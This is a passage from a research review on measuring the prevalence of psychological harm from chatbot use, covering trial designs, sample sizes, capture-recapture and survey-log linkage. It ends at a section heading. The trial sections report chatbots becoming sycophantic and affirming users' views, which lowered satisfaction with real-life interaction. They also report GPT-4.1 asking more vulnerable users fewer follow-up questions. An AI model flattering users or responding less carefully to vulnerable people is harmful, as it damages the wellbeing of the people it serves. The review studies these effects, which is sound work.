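A study can also miss harm if it starts after people have begun using a chatbot. Suppose a chatbot lowers a user's wellbeing by one point in the first two months and has no further effect. A study that begins in month six will find no change, and adjusting for wellbeing at the start of the study won't help, because the user's score has already dropped. Drug researchers avoid this problem by enrolling people as they begin a medicine. Chatbot researchers could recruit people who plan to download a companion app and survey them before they do.

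Such studies would have to be long. Guingrich and Graziano describe one in which 118 people got to know a chatbot called Mitsuku over three weeks and still did not regard it as a friend. Some effects may take much longer to develop. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment in which people stopped using AI, and loneliness fell more among those who had held ChatGPT accounts for longer.

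The product can also change during a study. The first Character.AI survey ran from September 2024 to September 2025 and the second from August 2025 to May 2026, and the team had no access to the company's records of updates. If an update made the characters colder, some users might have felt worse and others might have left. Replika removed its erotic role-play feature in early 2023, which distressed many users. Yuan and colleagues' search for users began that January, so some of the people they identified may have first posted in a Replika forum to protest or grieve.

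Staggered recruitment can help separate these effects. If wellbeing falls in the same calendar month for people who joined at different times, an update or an outside event is a likely cause. If it falls after the same number of months of use, length of use is more likely to matter. Companies could make this much easier by publishing dated lists of changes to their models' behaviour.

### From average change to a share of users

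The main results of these studies are average changes, differences and coefficients. Prevalence requires the share of users who became meaningfully worse, and an average cannot supply it. Three groups of users could all show an average fall of 0.1 points on a seven-point wellbeing scale:

| What happened | Average change | Share who fell by at least one point |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone fell by 0.1 points | −0.1 | 0% |
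| 10% fell by one point and the rest did not change | −0.1 | 10% |
| 30% fell by one point, 20% rose by one point and the rest did not change | −0.1 | 30% |

The third case is plausible, because chatbots seem to affect people in opposite ways. Yuan and colleagues interviewed 18 people, including a young woman who said Replika was enough for her and that she no longer saw the need for friends. Another interviewee, a man, had used a chatbot to rehearse a conversation with a friend because they kept running out of things to say.

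To estimate the share of users whose wellbeing declines, researchers should decide in advance how large a fall matters, ideally by tying it to impairment in daily life, as with the cut-offs for dependence scales. They should then count the people whose wellbeing fell by at least that much and had not recovered by the next survey. Requiring the fall to last excludes brief dips and some of the questionnaire's random error. Judging by the consistency of the answers in the Character.AI study, that error would make about 6% of people whose wellbeing had not changed appear to fall by a full point between two surveys.

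Researchers also need to make the same count among similar people who do not use chatbots. If 12% of new users and 9% of comparable non-users had a lasting fall, the excess would be three percentage points. Researchers should also show how much the result depends on the people who dropped out. If 15% of the 439 people who returned to the Character.AI study had worsened, the share of the original 1,182 who had worsened could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the dropouts had, to 68%, if all of them had. Researchers can narrow this range by making assumptions about the dropouts, but they should show how much of the precision comes from those assumptions.

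Folk and Dunn could already attempt such a count with the 979 people who completed all four waves. If 28% of them were social users, the sample would include about 274 users and 705 non-users. If 12% of users and 9% of non-users had lasting falls, the three-point difference would have a margin of error of about 4.4 points either way, so the true difference could easily be zero. Reducing the margin to 1.5 points would take about 3,200 users and as many non-users, all still answering at the final wave.

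## What do randomised experiments show about cause?

Even a study with thousands of users and non-users compares people who chose a chatbot with people who did not. Random assignment removes that difference because researchers decide who uses a chatbot, in effect by tossing a coin. The two groups will then on average start out alike in loneliness, temperament, money troubles and everything else, including things nobody measured. Any later gap in loneliness must come from the chatbot or from chance, and chance is an unlikely explanation if the trial is large enough. The gap is then an estimate of the net attributable harm.

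A trial can't measure prevalence by itself, because the researchers decide who takes part and how much they use the chatbot. The number of people who use chatbots, and how often, has to come from a survey. Suppose a trial shows that daily use raises the share of lonely people by two percentage points, and a survey shows that 4% of adults use a chatbot for company every day. If those users respond as the trial's volunteers did, their chatbot use raises the share of all adults who are lonely by 0.08 percentage points.

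### Assigned use and chosen use

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person one of three formats (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal or open-ended). The analysis covered 981 adults and more than 300,000 messages. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that disrupts the rest of life.

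The assigned conditions had no significant effect on these outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whatever their condition. One standard deviation more daily use was associated with about 0.10 points more emotional dependence on a five-point scale and 0.03 points more loneliness on a four-point scale. Because the experiment did not assign how much people used the chatbot, this association is no better protected against reverse causation than a survey result. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, found a similar link between heavy use and signs of dependence in ordinary ChatGPT traffic.

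In the first version of their paper, Fang and colleagues adjusted for daily time and reported that voice users ended up less lonely and less dependent than text users. But the format itself affected daily time, which averaged 4.4 minutes with text and 6.2 with the expressive voice. Someone who spends six minutes a day is unusually keen for a text user but typical for an expressive-voice user, so comparing the two undoes the random assignment. The later finding of no significant effects is safer to rely on. It concerns only differences between ways of using ChatGPT, because every participant used it.

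### Making a chatbot warmer or more flattering

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, altered the chatbot's manner directly. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The team used thousands of pairs of warm and cold replies to find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour, including humour, simulated emotion and personal disclosures. Adding a multiple of this direction makes the model friendlier, and subtracting one makes the model more formal. The team used this method to create five versions of the same model.

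The researchers assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the versions, and to either emotional or political topics, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session. The 2,028 appear to be the people whose answers supplied the UK AI Security Institute's figures on emotional use of AI. If so, those figures describe people who had signed up for a month of talking to a chatbot, who may be keener on AI than other adults.

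After a month, emotional health was the same with the friendly versions as with the formal ones. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), which rules out all but very small average effects. People who discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics (−0.06, interval −0.11 to −0.01). This does not necessarily mean that talking about feelings did harm, because compared with the single-session group, the emotional group was no worse off and the political group was slightly better off. However, the comparison with the single-session group is weaker evidence because people were not randomly assigned between the studies.

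Participants remained attached to the chatbots even as they enjoyed them less. In the first session, they rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the formal ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. Sadness that the week's conversations were over was about 6 points higher with the friendly versions, and it grew over the month. Much of the increase came in the final week, when everyone was about to lose access, so some of it may be ordinary regret at the end of a routine. The result of a behavioural test was less clear. At the end, 44% of participants gave up some of their own time to say goodbye to the chatbot, but those with the friendly versions were not significantly more likely to do so than those with the formal ones.

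Kirk and colleagues also classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, because they came to like the chatbot less but miss it more. The classification used only the direction of these two trends. If coin tosses had decided both directions, 25% of people would have landed in this group, so the 23% should not be quoted as a prevalence of dependence. The difference between the randomised groups is more informative. For every 23 people given a friendly version instead of a formal one, one extra person showed the pattern, a difference of about four percentage points. The effect was larger when a friendly version with emotional topics was compared with a formal version with politics, at one extra person for every 11.

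The steered model also became more sycophantic as it became warmer, so this trial cannot separate the effects of warmth and sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) kept the instructions on tone the same and varied only how the chatbot treated the user's views. The longest of their five studies split 1,364 Americans into four groups, which used an affirming chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Over three weeks, satisfaction with real-life social interactions averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the affirming group and 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. The team had registered the satisfaction measure as exploratory, so the result may not replicate.

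### Comparisons with something other than a chatbot

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano compared Replika with word games such as Wordle. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial with first-semester students, and 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* gives the size of the trial's effects. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* instead paid ChatGPT users to stop and used a browser extension to block 36 AI services.

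Two trials of purpose-built apps found benefits. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Flourish, a wellbeing app with a chatbot coach. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026) tested a single session of about 20 minutes in which a chatbot helps people question painful beliefs about a breakup.

| Chatbot or AI use | Comparison | People and length | Main result |
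|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, 10 minutes a day | Word games | 155 analysed, 21 days | No significant difference in loneliness or social health |
| Supportive chatbot, daily | Texting another student, or a one-sentence journal | 296, two weeks | Loneliness fell about 9% with a student and 2% with the chatbot or journal |
| Usual use after one day without AI | No AI for 14 days | 625, two weeks | Loneliness 0.10 standard deviations lower without AI |
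| Flourish app | Waiting list | 486 students, six weeks | Better mood (0.33 standard deviations) and slightly less loneliness, but no change in depression or anxiety |
| One breakup session | Questionnaires only | 254, one week and one month | Distress fell more with the chatbot, by 0.70 standard deviations at a week and 0.26 at a month |

The Replika trial had about 77 people in each group, enough to detect a difference of 0.45 standard deviations reliably but not one of 0.10 or 0.20. Its finding of no difference is therefore compatible with the small effects in the other trials. The trial offers some evidence that Replika is not quickly habit-forming for a typical adult. Among those who answered a follow-up survey four weeks after the trial, 22% of the chatbot group had kept using Replika, compared with 62% of the word-game group who had kept playing. More vulnerable participants did not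 report larger effects on their social lives, but the chatbot group included only 31 of them.

The deactivation trial comes closest to measuring what current use does to people. Those who gave up AI saw more people in person, and two weeks after the trial they were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the control group. Their mood and broader wellbeing did not change significantly. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said that without it they asked relatives or colleagues for help. If this explains the result, assistant chatbots may slightly increase loneliness among people who never confide in them, and a survey about companionship would miss this effect. However, participants knew which group they were in, and many may have expected a break from AI to do them good.

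Expectations could also have made the two apps look more effective than they are, because people on a waiting list or filling in questionnaires know they are getting no treatment. Cachia and colleagues, two of whom work for the company behind Flourish, acknowledge this. Both apps were built to change how people think or to encourage them to connect with others. Their results therefore show that chatbots can help, but they are a poor guide to the effects of talking to a Character.AI persona every night.

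### Who takes part, and for how long

Most volunteers for these trials were not the people of greatest concern. In Fang and colleagues' trial, 71.5% of participants had never used a companion chatbot, and after a week of use, participants scored an average of 1.45 for emotional dependence on a scale that starts at 1. The deactivation trial accepted only people willing to give up AI in return for $40 a week, which excluded anyone who couldn't bear to. None of these trials recruited schoolchildren.

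Dropout can also remove people who were harmed from the results. Fang and colleagues enrolled 2,539 people, but only 981 reached the final analysis. The trial excluded anyone who missed the daily task three days in a row, so it would not have counted someone who stopped because the conversations upset them. Kirk and colleagues kept 91% of those who started. In the deactivation trial, 86% of the group that gave up AI for two weeks completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the control group, perhaps because the first group could earn an $80 bonus and the second less than $6. The estimates were similar after the team reweighted the data to account for the difference in completion rates.

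The doses were also small. Fang and colleagues' participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, or about 37 minutes a week, while the Replika and ChatGPT users whom Manoli and colleagues surveyed all spent more than three hours a week. None of the trials followed people for as long as two months, which matters because the effects of a chat seem to depend on when researchers measure them. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) measured loneliness before and after daily chats for a week and found it about 7.6 points lower afterwards. Kirk and colleagues also saw mood improve straight after conversations with the friendly versions, and would have reported a benefit if they had measured only that. But the improvement shrank over the month, and they found no effect on emotional health.

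Researchers can't ethically assign a suicidal teenager to use a flattering chatbot for a year. Taking a chatbot away is easier to justify. A team could offer heavy companion users money to stop for a few months, but it would need to provide support, given how distressed some users become during outages.

### How many people a trial needs

A trial can detect a small average change with a few hundred people in each group, but counting uncommon bad outcomes takes far more. Suppose a bad outcome affects a share p₁ of people without the chatbot and p₂ with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, a trial needs roughly this many people in each group:

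n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For a rise from 1% to 1.5%, n is about 7,700. If the same proportion dropped out as in Fang and colleagues' trial, researchers would have to enrol about 40,000 people.

Kirk and colleagues compared about 800 people using friendly versions of a chatbot with about 800 using formal ones. With groups that size, a rise in the rate of a severe harm from 1% to 1.5% would mean about 12 cases against 8, and the trial would have detected it only about one time in seven. It could have reliably detected only a tripling, from 1% to 3%. Trials of this size that find no effect on average wellbeing therefore provide almost no evidence about severe harms. They could easily miss a rise of half a percentage point, which among 100 million users would be 500,000 people.

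Milder harms can be detected with smaller trials. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% takes about 680 people per group, which several of these teams could have recruited. But they reported average scores, and seldom the share of people in each group who had become meaningfully worse. For the rarer outcomes, probably only chatbot companies could run large enough trials, by switching a feature on for a random subset of users and surveying users with and without it.

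### Gains and losses that cancel

Because each participant is in only one group, the number of people harmed remains uncertain even when the average effect is clear. In the breakup trial, among those who answered, 84.8% of the chatbot group and 68.5% of the control group were less distressed after a week. The results would be the same whether the chatbot helped 16.3% of people and kept nobody from improving, or helped all of the 31.5% who would not otherwise have improved and kept 15.2% from improving who otherwise would have.

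The range is narrower for rare outcomes. If a bad outcome rises from 1% to 1.5%, the chatbot caused it in at least 0.5% and at most 1.5% of people.

The effects probably vary between people. When participants in the deactivation trial described how two weeks without AI had affected their social interactions, 41.5% of the answers mentioned improvement, 42.3% little or no change, and 8.8% worse or mixed results. These answers are people's own guesses about cause, so they have the same problems as survey answers about whether a chatbot harmed someone. Comparing the spread of scores in each group would give better evidence, because a chatbot that raises some people's scores and lowers others' will usually widen the spread. Researchers could also have the same people alternate several times between weeks with and without AI, and look for those who reliably do worse with it. The periods without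 AI would have to be long, because the benefit of the two-week break was still present two weeks after it ended.

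## Why do the estimates disagree, and can they be combined?

Surveys, clinicians, volunteered reports, logs and trials give figures from 0.048% to 55.1%, a more than thousandfold range, largely because they measure different things:

| Source | Figure | Group and period | Threshold | Share of what | Claim about cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | 0.048% | Claude, one week in December 2025 | User appears to have adopted a false belief | Conversations | Chatbot's part visible in the log |
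| OpenAI | 0.07% | ChatGPT, a given week in 2025 | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | Users active that week | None |
| Danish psychiatric records | 0.07% | One region, September 2022 to June 2025 | Note compatible with harm from a chatbot | Psychiatric patients | Possible contribution |
| OpenAI | 0.15% | ChatGPT, a given week in 2025 | Potentially heightened attachment | Users active that week | None |
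| Kirk and colleagues | About 4 points more with a friendly chatbot | British adults, four weeks | Liking the chatbot less but missing it more | Trial participants | Random assignment |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 10.5% | Replika and Character.AI, 2023 to 2025 | Observable relational harm | Donated conversations | Link to the chatbot visible in the text |
| Milton and colleagues | 26% | Americans aged 18–25, at the time of the survey | Feeling dependent | Weekly chatbot users | User's own judgement |
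| Perlis and colleagues | 32.0%, against 25.9% of other adults | American adults, past two weeks | PHQ-9 score of 10 or more | Daily AI users | Association only |
| American psychologists | 36% | Survey in April 2026 | Dependency in at least one patient | Psychologists whose patients had ongoing chats | Clinician's impression |
| Morrin and colleagues | 55.1% | Support group's form, August 2025 to February 2026 | Delusions described | Submitted accounts | Writer's belief |

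An average of these figures would not describe any actual population. Only two rows compare groups, and only Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to them.

### How much of the gap is definition?

Estimates of companionship use can differ widely even within one sample, depending on the definition. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports the Stanford survey that preceded the year-long Character.AI follow-up. Of the 1,131 American users surveyed, 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their relationship with the chatbot they used most. Among the 237 who also donated chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that a language model classed as companionship.

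The 92.9% figure may be too high. The paper also reports that 47.8% of donors with some other main purpose had such a conversation. Both figures can be right only if at least 205 donors named companionship as their main purpose, but only about 133 people in the whole survey did. Even without the 92.9% figure, the share of companionship users more than quadruples from one survey question to the next.

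Estimates of exposure have the same problem. According to *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study at a German clinic, published estimates of the share of people who use these chatbots for mental health range from roughly 25% to 50%. Some come from surveys of the general population and others from surveys of chatbot users.

Differences in definition can also explain much of the widest gap between surveys and logs. The 26% of young adults who felt dependent is about 170 times OpenAI's 0.15% for heightened attachment. However, only five of the 74 people who felt dependent used chatbots for anything like companionship. Those five are 1.7% of the sample, so leaving out practical dependence shrinks the gap to about elevenfold. The rest would disappear if attached users showed their attachment in conversation about one week in eleven. Both figures could therefore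 be correct, but nobody has measured how often attached users show it, and five people are too few for a reliable estimate.

### From a week to a year

OpenAI's weekly rate of 0.15% for heightened attachment could correspond to a yearly rate of anywhere from 0.15% to almost 8% in a stable group of users, depending on how often the same people recur. If each week's cases are independent, a user's chance of showing no heightened attachment for 52 weeks is (1 − 0.0015)⁵², or 92.5%, so the yearly rate is 7.5%.

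Real cases probably fall somewhere between these extremes. If each affected user has one unbroken spell lasting D weeks on average, the yearly figure is roughly 0.15% × (1 + 51/D):

| Average length of a spell | Share of users affected in a year |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 7.8% |
| 4 weeks | 2.1% |
| 10 weeks | 0.9% |
| 26 weeks | 0.4% |
| Permanent | 0.15% |

The high yearly figures are less alarming than they look, because a problem has to last to count as subclinical harm, and hardly anyone in the top row would meet that condition. The number of people with a lasting problem depends on the length of the spells, which we can't work out from either the 7.5% or the 0.15% figure.

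Some evidence points towards repeated cases. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Jason Phang and colleagues from OpenAI and MIT used classifiers to find emotional cues, such as expressions of affection or requests for support, in the voice conversations of about 6,000 heavy users. Most users showed most of these cues rarely or never, while a small number showed them in more than half of their conversations. If attachment is this concentrated among ordinary users, the yearly figure is nearer the bottom of the table. But the team chose these users for their heavy use of voice mode, and an emotional cue is much weaker evidence of a problem than OpenAI's later category.

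The yearly rate could even be lower than the weekly one, because frequent users are more likely to appear in any given week. Suppose 100 people use a chatbot every week and another 400 use it one week in four, so each week has 200 users. If two of the people who use it every week are attached to it, the weekly rate is two in 200, or 1%, and the yearly rate is two in 500, or 0.4%.

### Figures that agree by accident

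The Danish study and OpenAI's estimate of possible psychosis or mania both give 0.07%, and Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for reality distortion in 0.076% of conversations. The similarity of these figures does not make them three independent confirmations of one rate.

The two figures measure very different things. The Danish figure is the share of psychiatric patients whose notes over 33 months suggested that a chatbot had contributed to their symptoms. OpenAI's is the share of users with possible symptoms in one week, whatever the cause. The rate among the Danish patients would be far above 0.07% if they were counted OpenAI's way, since psychiatric services treat people for psychosis. Most ChatGPT users have no psychiatric notes, so the Danish method would probably give a rate far below 0.07% for them.

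Converting the percentages into numbers of people shows the mismatch. If 280,000 of the Danish region's 1.4 million inhabitants used ChatGPT every week, OpenAI's rate would imply about 196 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania each week. The records yielded 38 patients with problems of any kind in almost three years. Matching figures support each other only if they estimate the same quantity by methods with different weaknesses.

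### Multiplying up from recorded cases

Epidemiologists have a standard way to estimate how many cases of food poisoning go unrecorded. FoodNet, an American surveillance network, describes the steps that lead to a recorded case. Someone is exposed to an organism, falls ill, seeks care and gives a specimen. A laboratory then tests for the right organism, finds it and reports the result. Cases drop out at every step, so the counts form a pyramid with recorded cases at the top. This surveillance pyramid sorts cases by how close they came to being recorded, whereas a harm pyramid sorts them by severity.

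To work back down, researchers divide the recorded cases by the share captured at each stage. Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets*, illustrate this with 1,000 reported infections. If 55% of the infected people who attend healthcare appear in the reports, about 1,800 attended. If 60% of people with symptoms attend, about 3,000 had symptoms, and if 90% of infections cause symptoms, there were about 3,300 infections. (Without rounding at each step, the answer is nearer 3,400.)

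The capture rates are uncertain. *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States*, which explains the methods behind American estimates for 2019, gives each rate a range of plausible values. The researchers draw 10,000 random values for each rate, repeat the multiplication with each set of values, and report the mean and the middle 90% of the results. They also let some rates vary between patients. A survey of the general population shows how age, fever and bloody diarrhoea affect the chance of seeing a doctor, and a patient who had a 20% chance counts as five people.

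The same method could be applied to chatbot harm. Suppose that a region's health records contain 100 people in a year who became lonelier, more dependent or less able to function, with a note that mentions a chatbot. All the rates below are invented:

| Stage | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| An affected person sees a clinician | 10% | 5–20% |
| The chatbot comes up in the consultation | 25% | 12.5–50% |
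| The clinician writes it down | 50% | 35–70% |
| A search of the records finds the note | 80% | 70–90% |

The best guesses for the four rates multiply to 1%, so the 100 recorded cases correspond to about 10,000 people. The total would be about 1,600 if all four rates were at the top of their ranges and about 65,000 if all were at the bottom. Rates drawn at random from these ranges would seldom all be extreme together, and about 90% of draws would give a total between 3,800 and 27,000.

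Some of these people would have got worse even without a chatbot. If the chatbot made the difference for half of them, with a range of 33% to 75%, it would account for about 5,000 cases, with 90% of draws between 1,700 and 15,000. In a region with 300,000 regular users, that would be 1.7% of users, with a range of 0.6% to 5%. Food poisoning researchers make a similar estimate when they work out what share of infections came from food, and for several major pathogens they relied on the opinions of 48 experts. For chatbots, trials and matched comparisons would be a better source than opinion.

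A range this wide is still useful for deciding what to measure next. Most of the spread comes from the first two rows, and a population survey could narrow both by asking people who got worse whether they saw a clinician and whether they mentioned the chatbot.

Gibbons and colleagues also give reasons not to borrow multipliers. The right multiplier often differs by disease, country, age and sex, and intensive media coverage can lead more people to see a doctor. A multiplier from 2025 would therefore overcorrect the records for 2026 if news about chatbots had prompted more patients to speak up. The American estimates are a cautionary example, because for one bacterium with poor data, the researchers borrowed a multiplier for unreported cases from nine other pathogens, whose multipliers ranged from 7 to 297.

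### Inferring missed cases from two lists

Capture-recapture estimates the number of missed cases without knowing any capture rates. Biologists developed it to count animals, and it needs two lists of cases from the same population and period. If the first list has n₁ people, the second has n₂ and m people appear on both, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose clinicians list 200 people harmed by chatbots, a support group lists 100, and 20 are on both lists. The clinicians found 20 of the support group's 100 cases, which suggests they find about a fifth of all cases. Their 200 cases then imply a total of about 1,000. The two lists together contain 280 different people, so about 720 would be missing from both.

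The formula works only if being on one list does not change a person's chance of being on the other. Differences in severity break this condition, because someone who has been in hospital is more likely than someone who is mildly lonely both to be known to a clinician and to contact a support group. Suppose there are 100 severe cases and 900 mild ones, and each list independently catches 60% of the severe cases and 2% of the mild ones. Each list will have about 78 people, with about 36 on both, so the formula gives a total of about 170 instead of 1,000. The estimate misses most of the mild cases, and researchers could not detect the error from the two lists.

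Analysing severe and mild cases separately would correct the estimate for the severe ones. For the mild ones, the expected number of people on both lists is 0.36, so about 70% of the time nobody would be on both and the formula would require dividing by zero.

Cases also pass directly from one existing collection to another. Journalists referred some of the 19 people whose logs Moore and colleagues studied, and some participants had already appeared in prominent news coverage. A list of news cases and a list of research participants would therefore overlap heavily even if both had missed many cases, and the estimate would be too low. Conversely, if people who find a good therapist no longer feel the need to write to a support group, lists from therapists and support groups will overlap too little and the estimate will be too high. With three or more lists, researchers can model some of these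 links, but they still have to make assumptions about people who appear on none of them.

Capture-recapture also requires matching people across lists. The accounts that Morrin and colleagues received had no direct or indirect identifiers, which protects the people who wrote them but makes it impossible to check whether other lists include the same people. Where lists do hold identifiers, a trusted third party could compare them in coded form and release only the size of the overlap. Even then, the method would be worth trying only for severe harm, using lists that were not recruited from each other.

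### Joining survey answers to chat logs

Linking people's survey answers to their chat logs is the most promising way to combine sources for milder harm. The survey can record a person's mood, friendships and sleep, and the logs can show what they and the chatbot wrote. Researchers can then find out what each source misses.

*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) is the largest such study by number of conversations. It covers 187,093 conversations from 766 people in the United States, Britain and Canada who had completed the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire that omits the PHQ-9's question about suicidal thoughts. The 195 people who scored 10 or more, the threshold for moderate symptoms, had more conversations about mental health (5.7%, compared with 3.1% for the others) and about loneliness or isolation (2.2%, compared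 with 0.8%). They also used ChatGPT more between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m.

These differences are clear on average but are a poor guide to any one person's symptoms. The team trained models to predict from language alone who had scored 10 or more. Given one person above the threshold and one below, the best model would rank them correctly 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At its default setting, it detected 48.7% of the 195 people above the threshold. It flagged about 278 people in total, and only 34.1% of them were above the threshold. Many people with depressive symptoms evidently use ChatGPT much as everyone else does. A log study could therefore find little distress, and a survey a great deal, among the same users. The questionnaire covered only the previous two weeks while the chat histories went back further, which may have weakened the link between language and scores.

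In the Stanford study, survey and log measures also led to different conclusions about intensity of use. When Zhang and colleagues identified companionship use from survey answers, self-reported intensity of chatbot use was associated with higher wellbeing. This association disappeared when they identified companionship use from donated chats, though the smaller sample made the estimate less certain. Companionship use itself was associated with lower wellbeing under all three definitions, with coefficients of −0.48, −0.32 and −0.27. The agreement among these results is more persuasive than any one of them, but they are all correlations.

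In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) linked conversations to scores for depression, anxiety and loneliness, using donated chats from Replika and Character.AI and chats from 110 people who talked to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 weekly for four weeks. In exploratory comparisons, GPT-4.1 asked people with higher scores fewer follow-up questions. The team treated the scores as signs of existing risk, so the study describes how chatbots respond to vulnerable people, not whether those people got worse.

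Its donated chats are probably not independent of those that Nguyen and colleagues labelled, because both teams reused an earlier collection from users of the same two apps, and they share a member. Chu and colleagues kept only 145 of 553 donated transcripts after removing role-play and very short chats, so even a perfectly accurate estimate of harm would describe only about a quarter of the donated transcripts.

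Companies can link the two kinds of data without asking anyone to upload a file. Phang and colleagues showed ChatGPT users a pop-up survey and matched the 4,076 responses to internal account numbers. Users who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend also had more conversations with emotional cues, which suggests that the classifiers were detecting something real. But the researchers asked users how they saw ChatGPT, not whether their lives had got worse. The comparison with classifiers included only around 400 users, those who had completed the survey and whose conversations were mostly in English. The pop-up also appeared only on the website, although the voice mode under study had begun as a feature of the phone app.

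### Who agrees to share, and who controls the data

People who donate their chats differ from people who do not. The Stanford team paid $4 for the survey and another $20 for chat logs, and 21% of respondents donated. Donors had to install a browser extension, which favoured people who were good with computers, and they could choose which conversations to share. They may leave out conversations they are ashamed of, or share only those with a character because they are proud of the relationship. In the collection that Nguyen and colleagues used, 37 of the 167 donors sent only screenshots of fragments.

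Linked surveys allow a partial correction because people who keep their chats private have still answered the survey questions. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 respondents are lonely. Of these, 80 donate their chat logs, and 20% of those donors show signs of harm. Of the other 800 respondents, 120 donate, and 5% of those donors show signs of harm. The raw rate among all donors is 11%, but it falls to 8% when lonely donors are weighted to match their one-fifth share of respondents. Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman correction for the same purpose. Neither method can correct for a reason to refuse that the survey did not ask about, such as having written about an affair.

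The timing of consent also matters. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, the researchers asked for the Replika chats only at the end, because people may write differently if they expect others to read their chats. But by then participants know what their chats contain, and those with the most to hide can refuse. Asking at the end is still preferable if the team reports how many people refused and how their survey answers differed from those of people who agreed.

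Outside teams depend on donated data because companies hold the complete records. Phang and colleagues had those records but worked largely inside the company that sells the product. A better arrangement would have an outside team run the survey and get each participant's permission. The company would then run a published classifier on those participants' accounts and return only weekly labels, not the conversations. It would never see the survey answers. Phang and colleagues' classifiers already produced such labels without anyone reading the conversations, so the technical obstacle is small.

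### A study that could give a defensible estimate

The following design combines a random sample, repeated surveys, clinical interviews, linked logs and an experiment. The numbers are for adults in one country who use any chatbot at least weekly for company, comfort or personal advice.

1. **Fix the outcome in advance.** A case is a person who becomes lonelier, more emotionally dependent or less able to function by a stated amount within six months, is still worse at 12 months, and has no diagnosable disorder or emergency.
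2. **Screen about 33,000 adults.** The team draws them at random from a population register or a list of addresses, not from an online panel. If 8% use chatbots emotionally every week, as in the UK AI Security Institute's survey, the screening will find about 2,600. If the true share is 4%, the team will have to screen twice as many.
3. **Recruit as many similar non-users.** The team matches them on age, income, health, loneliness and recent life events. Those who take up a chatbot during the year form a separate group, for which the study has a record of life before use.
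4. **Survey everyone at the start, at six months and at 12 months.**
5. **Have clinicians interview about 600 people.** Their judgements, made without knowing the survey scores, let the team check the thresholds and estimate how many apparent cases are diagnosable illness.
6. **Ask for permission to link logs at the final survey.** Companies return weekly labels for those who agree.
7. **Then offer a random half of the users a paid break of three months, with support available.** Running this last keeps it from altering the main count.

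If 70% of participants complete all three surveys, about 1,850 users and 1,850 non-users will remain. Suppose that 5% of the users and 3% of the non-users meet the definition. The rate among users would have a margin of error of about one percentage point, and the excess over non-users would be two points, give or take 1.3. These results would support a claim that specifies a group, a period, a threshold and a denominator. They would also provide an estimate of the net effect, which would depend on how well the two groups match. The paid break would involve too few people to count individual cases, but if average loneliness did not fall among those offered it, the two-point excess would look less like an effect of the chatbot.

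The team could use the linked logs to extend the estimate to a company's whole user base. About 92 of the 1,850 users would be cases. If 40% of those 92 shared their logs, the team could check a classifier against 37 known cases and estimate its sensitivity to within about 16 percentage points. The company could then run the same classifier on a random sample of all accounts each year, and the outside team could correct the result for the classifier's measured errors. The first corrected figures would be rough, but each new group of participants would add known cases and narrow the range.

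Such a study would find too few severe cases to estimate how common they are. At a yearly rate of 0.1%, about two of the 1,850 users would be affected. Counting cases of psychosis or suicidal crisis would still require a case-card network of clinicians. The large survey could help correct that network's count by measuring how readily people tell a clinician about their chatbot use.

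## What shape is the pyramid of harm?

We could infer the number of severe cases from the number of mild ones, or the reverse, only if we knew the shape of the harm pyramid, the distribution of cases by severity. This would spare researchers a second study, since counting severe cases requires a network of clinicians and counting mild ones requires a large survey. People usually draw the pyramid with many mild cases at the base and a few deaths at the top. The idea comes from workplace safety, where researchers have argued for decades over what can be inferred about major accidents from the number of minor ones.

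### Heinrich's ratio

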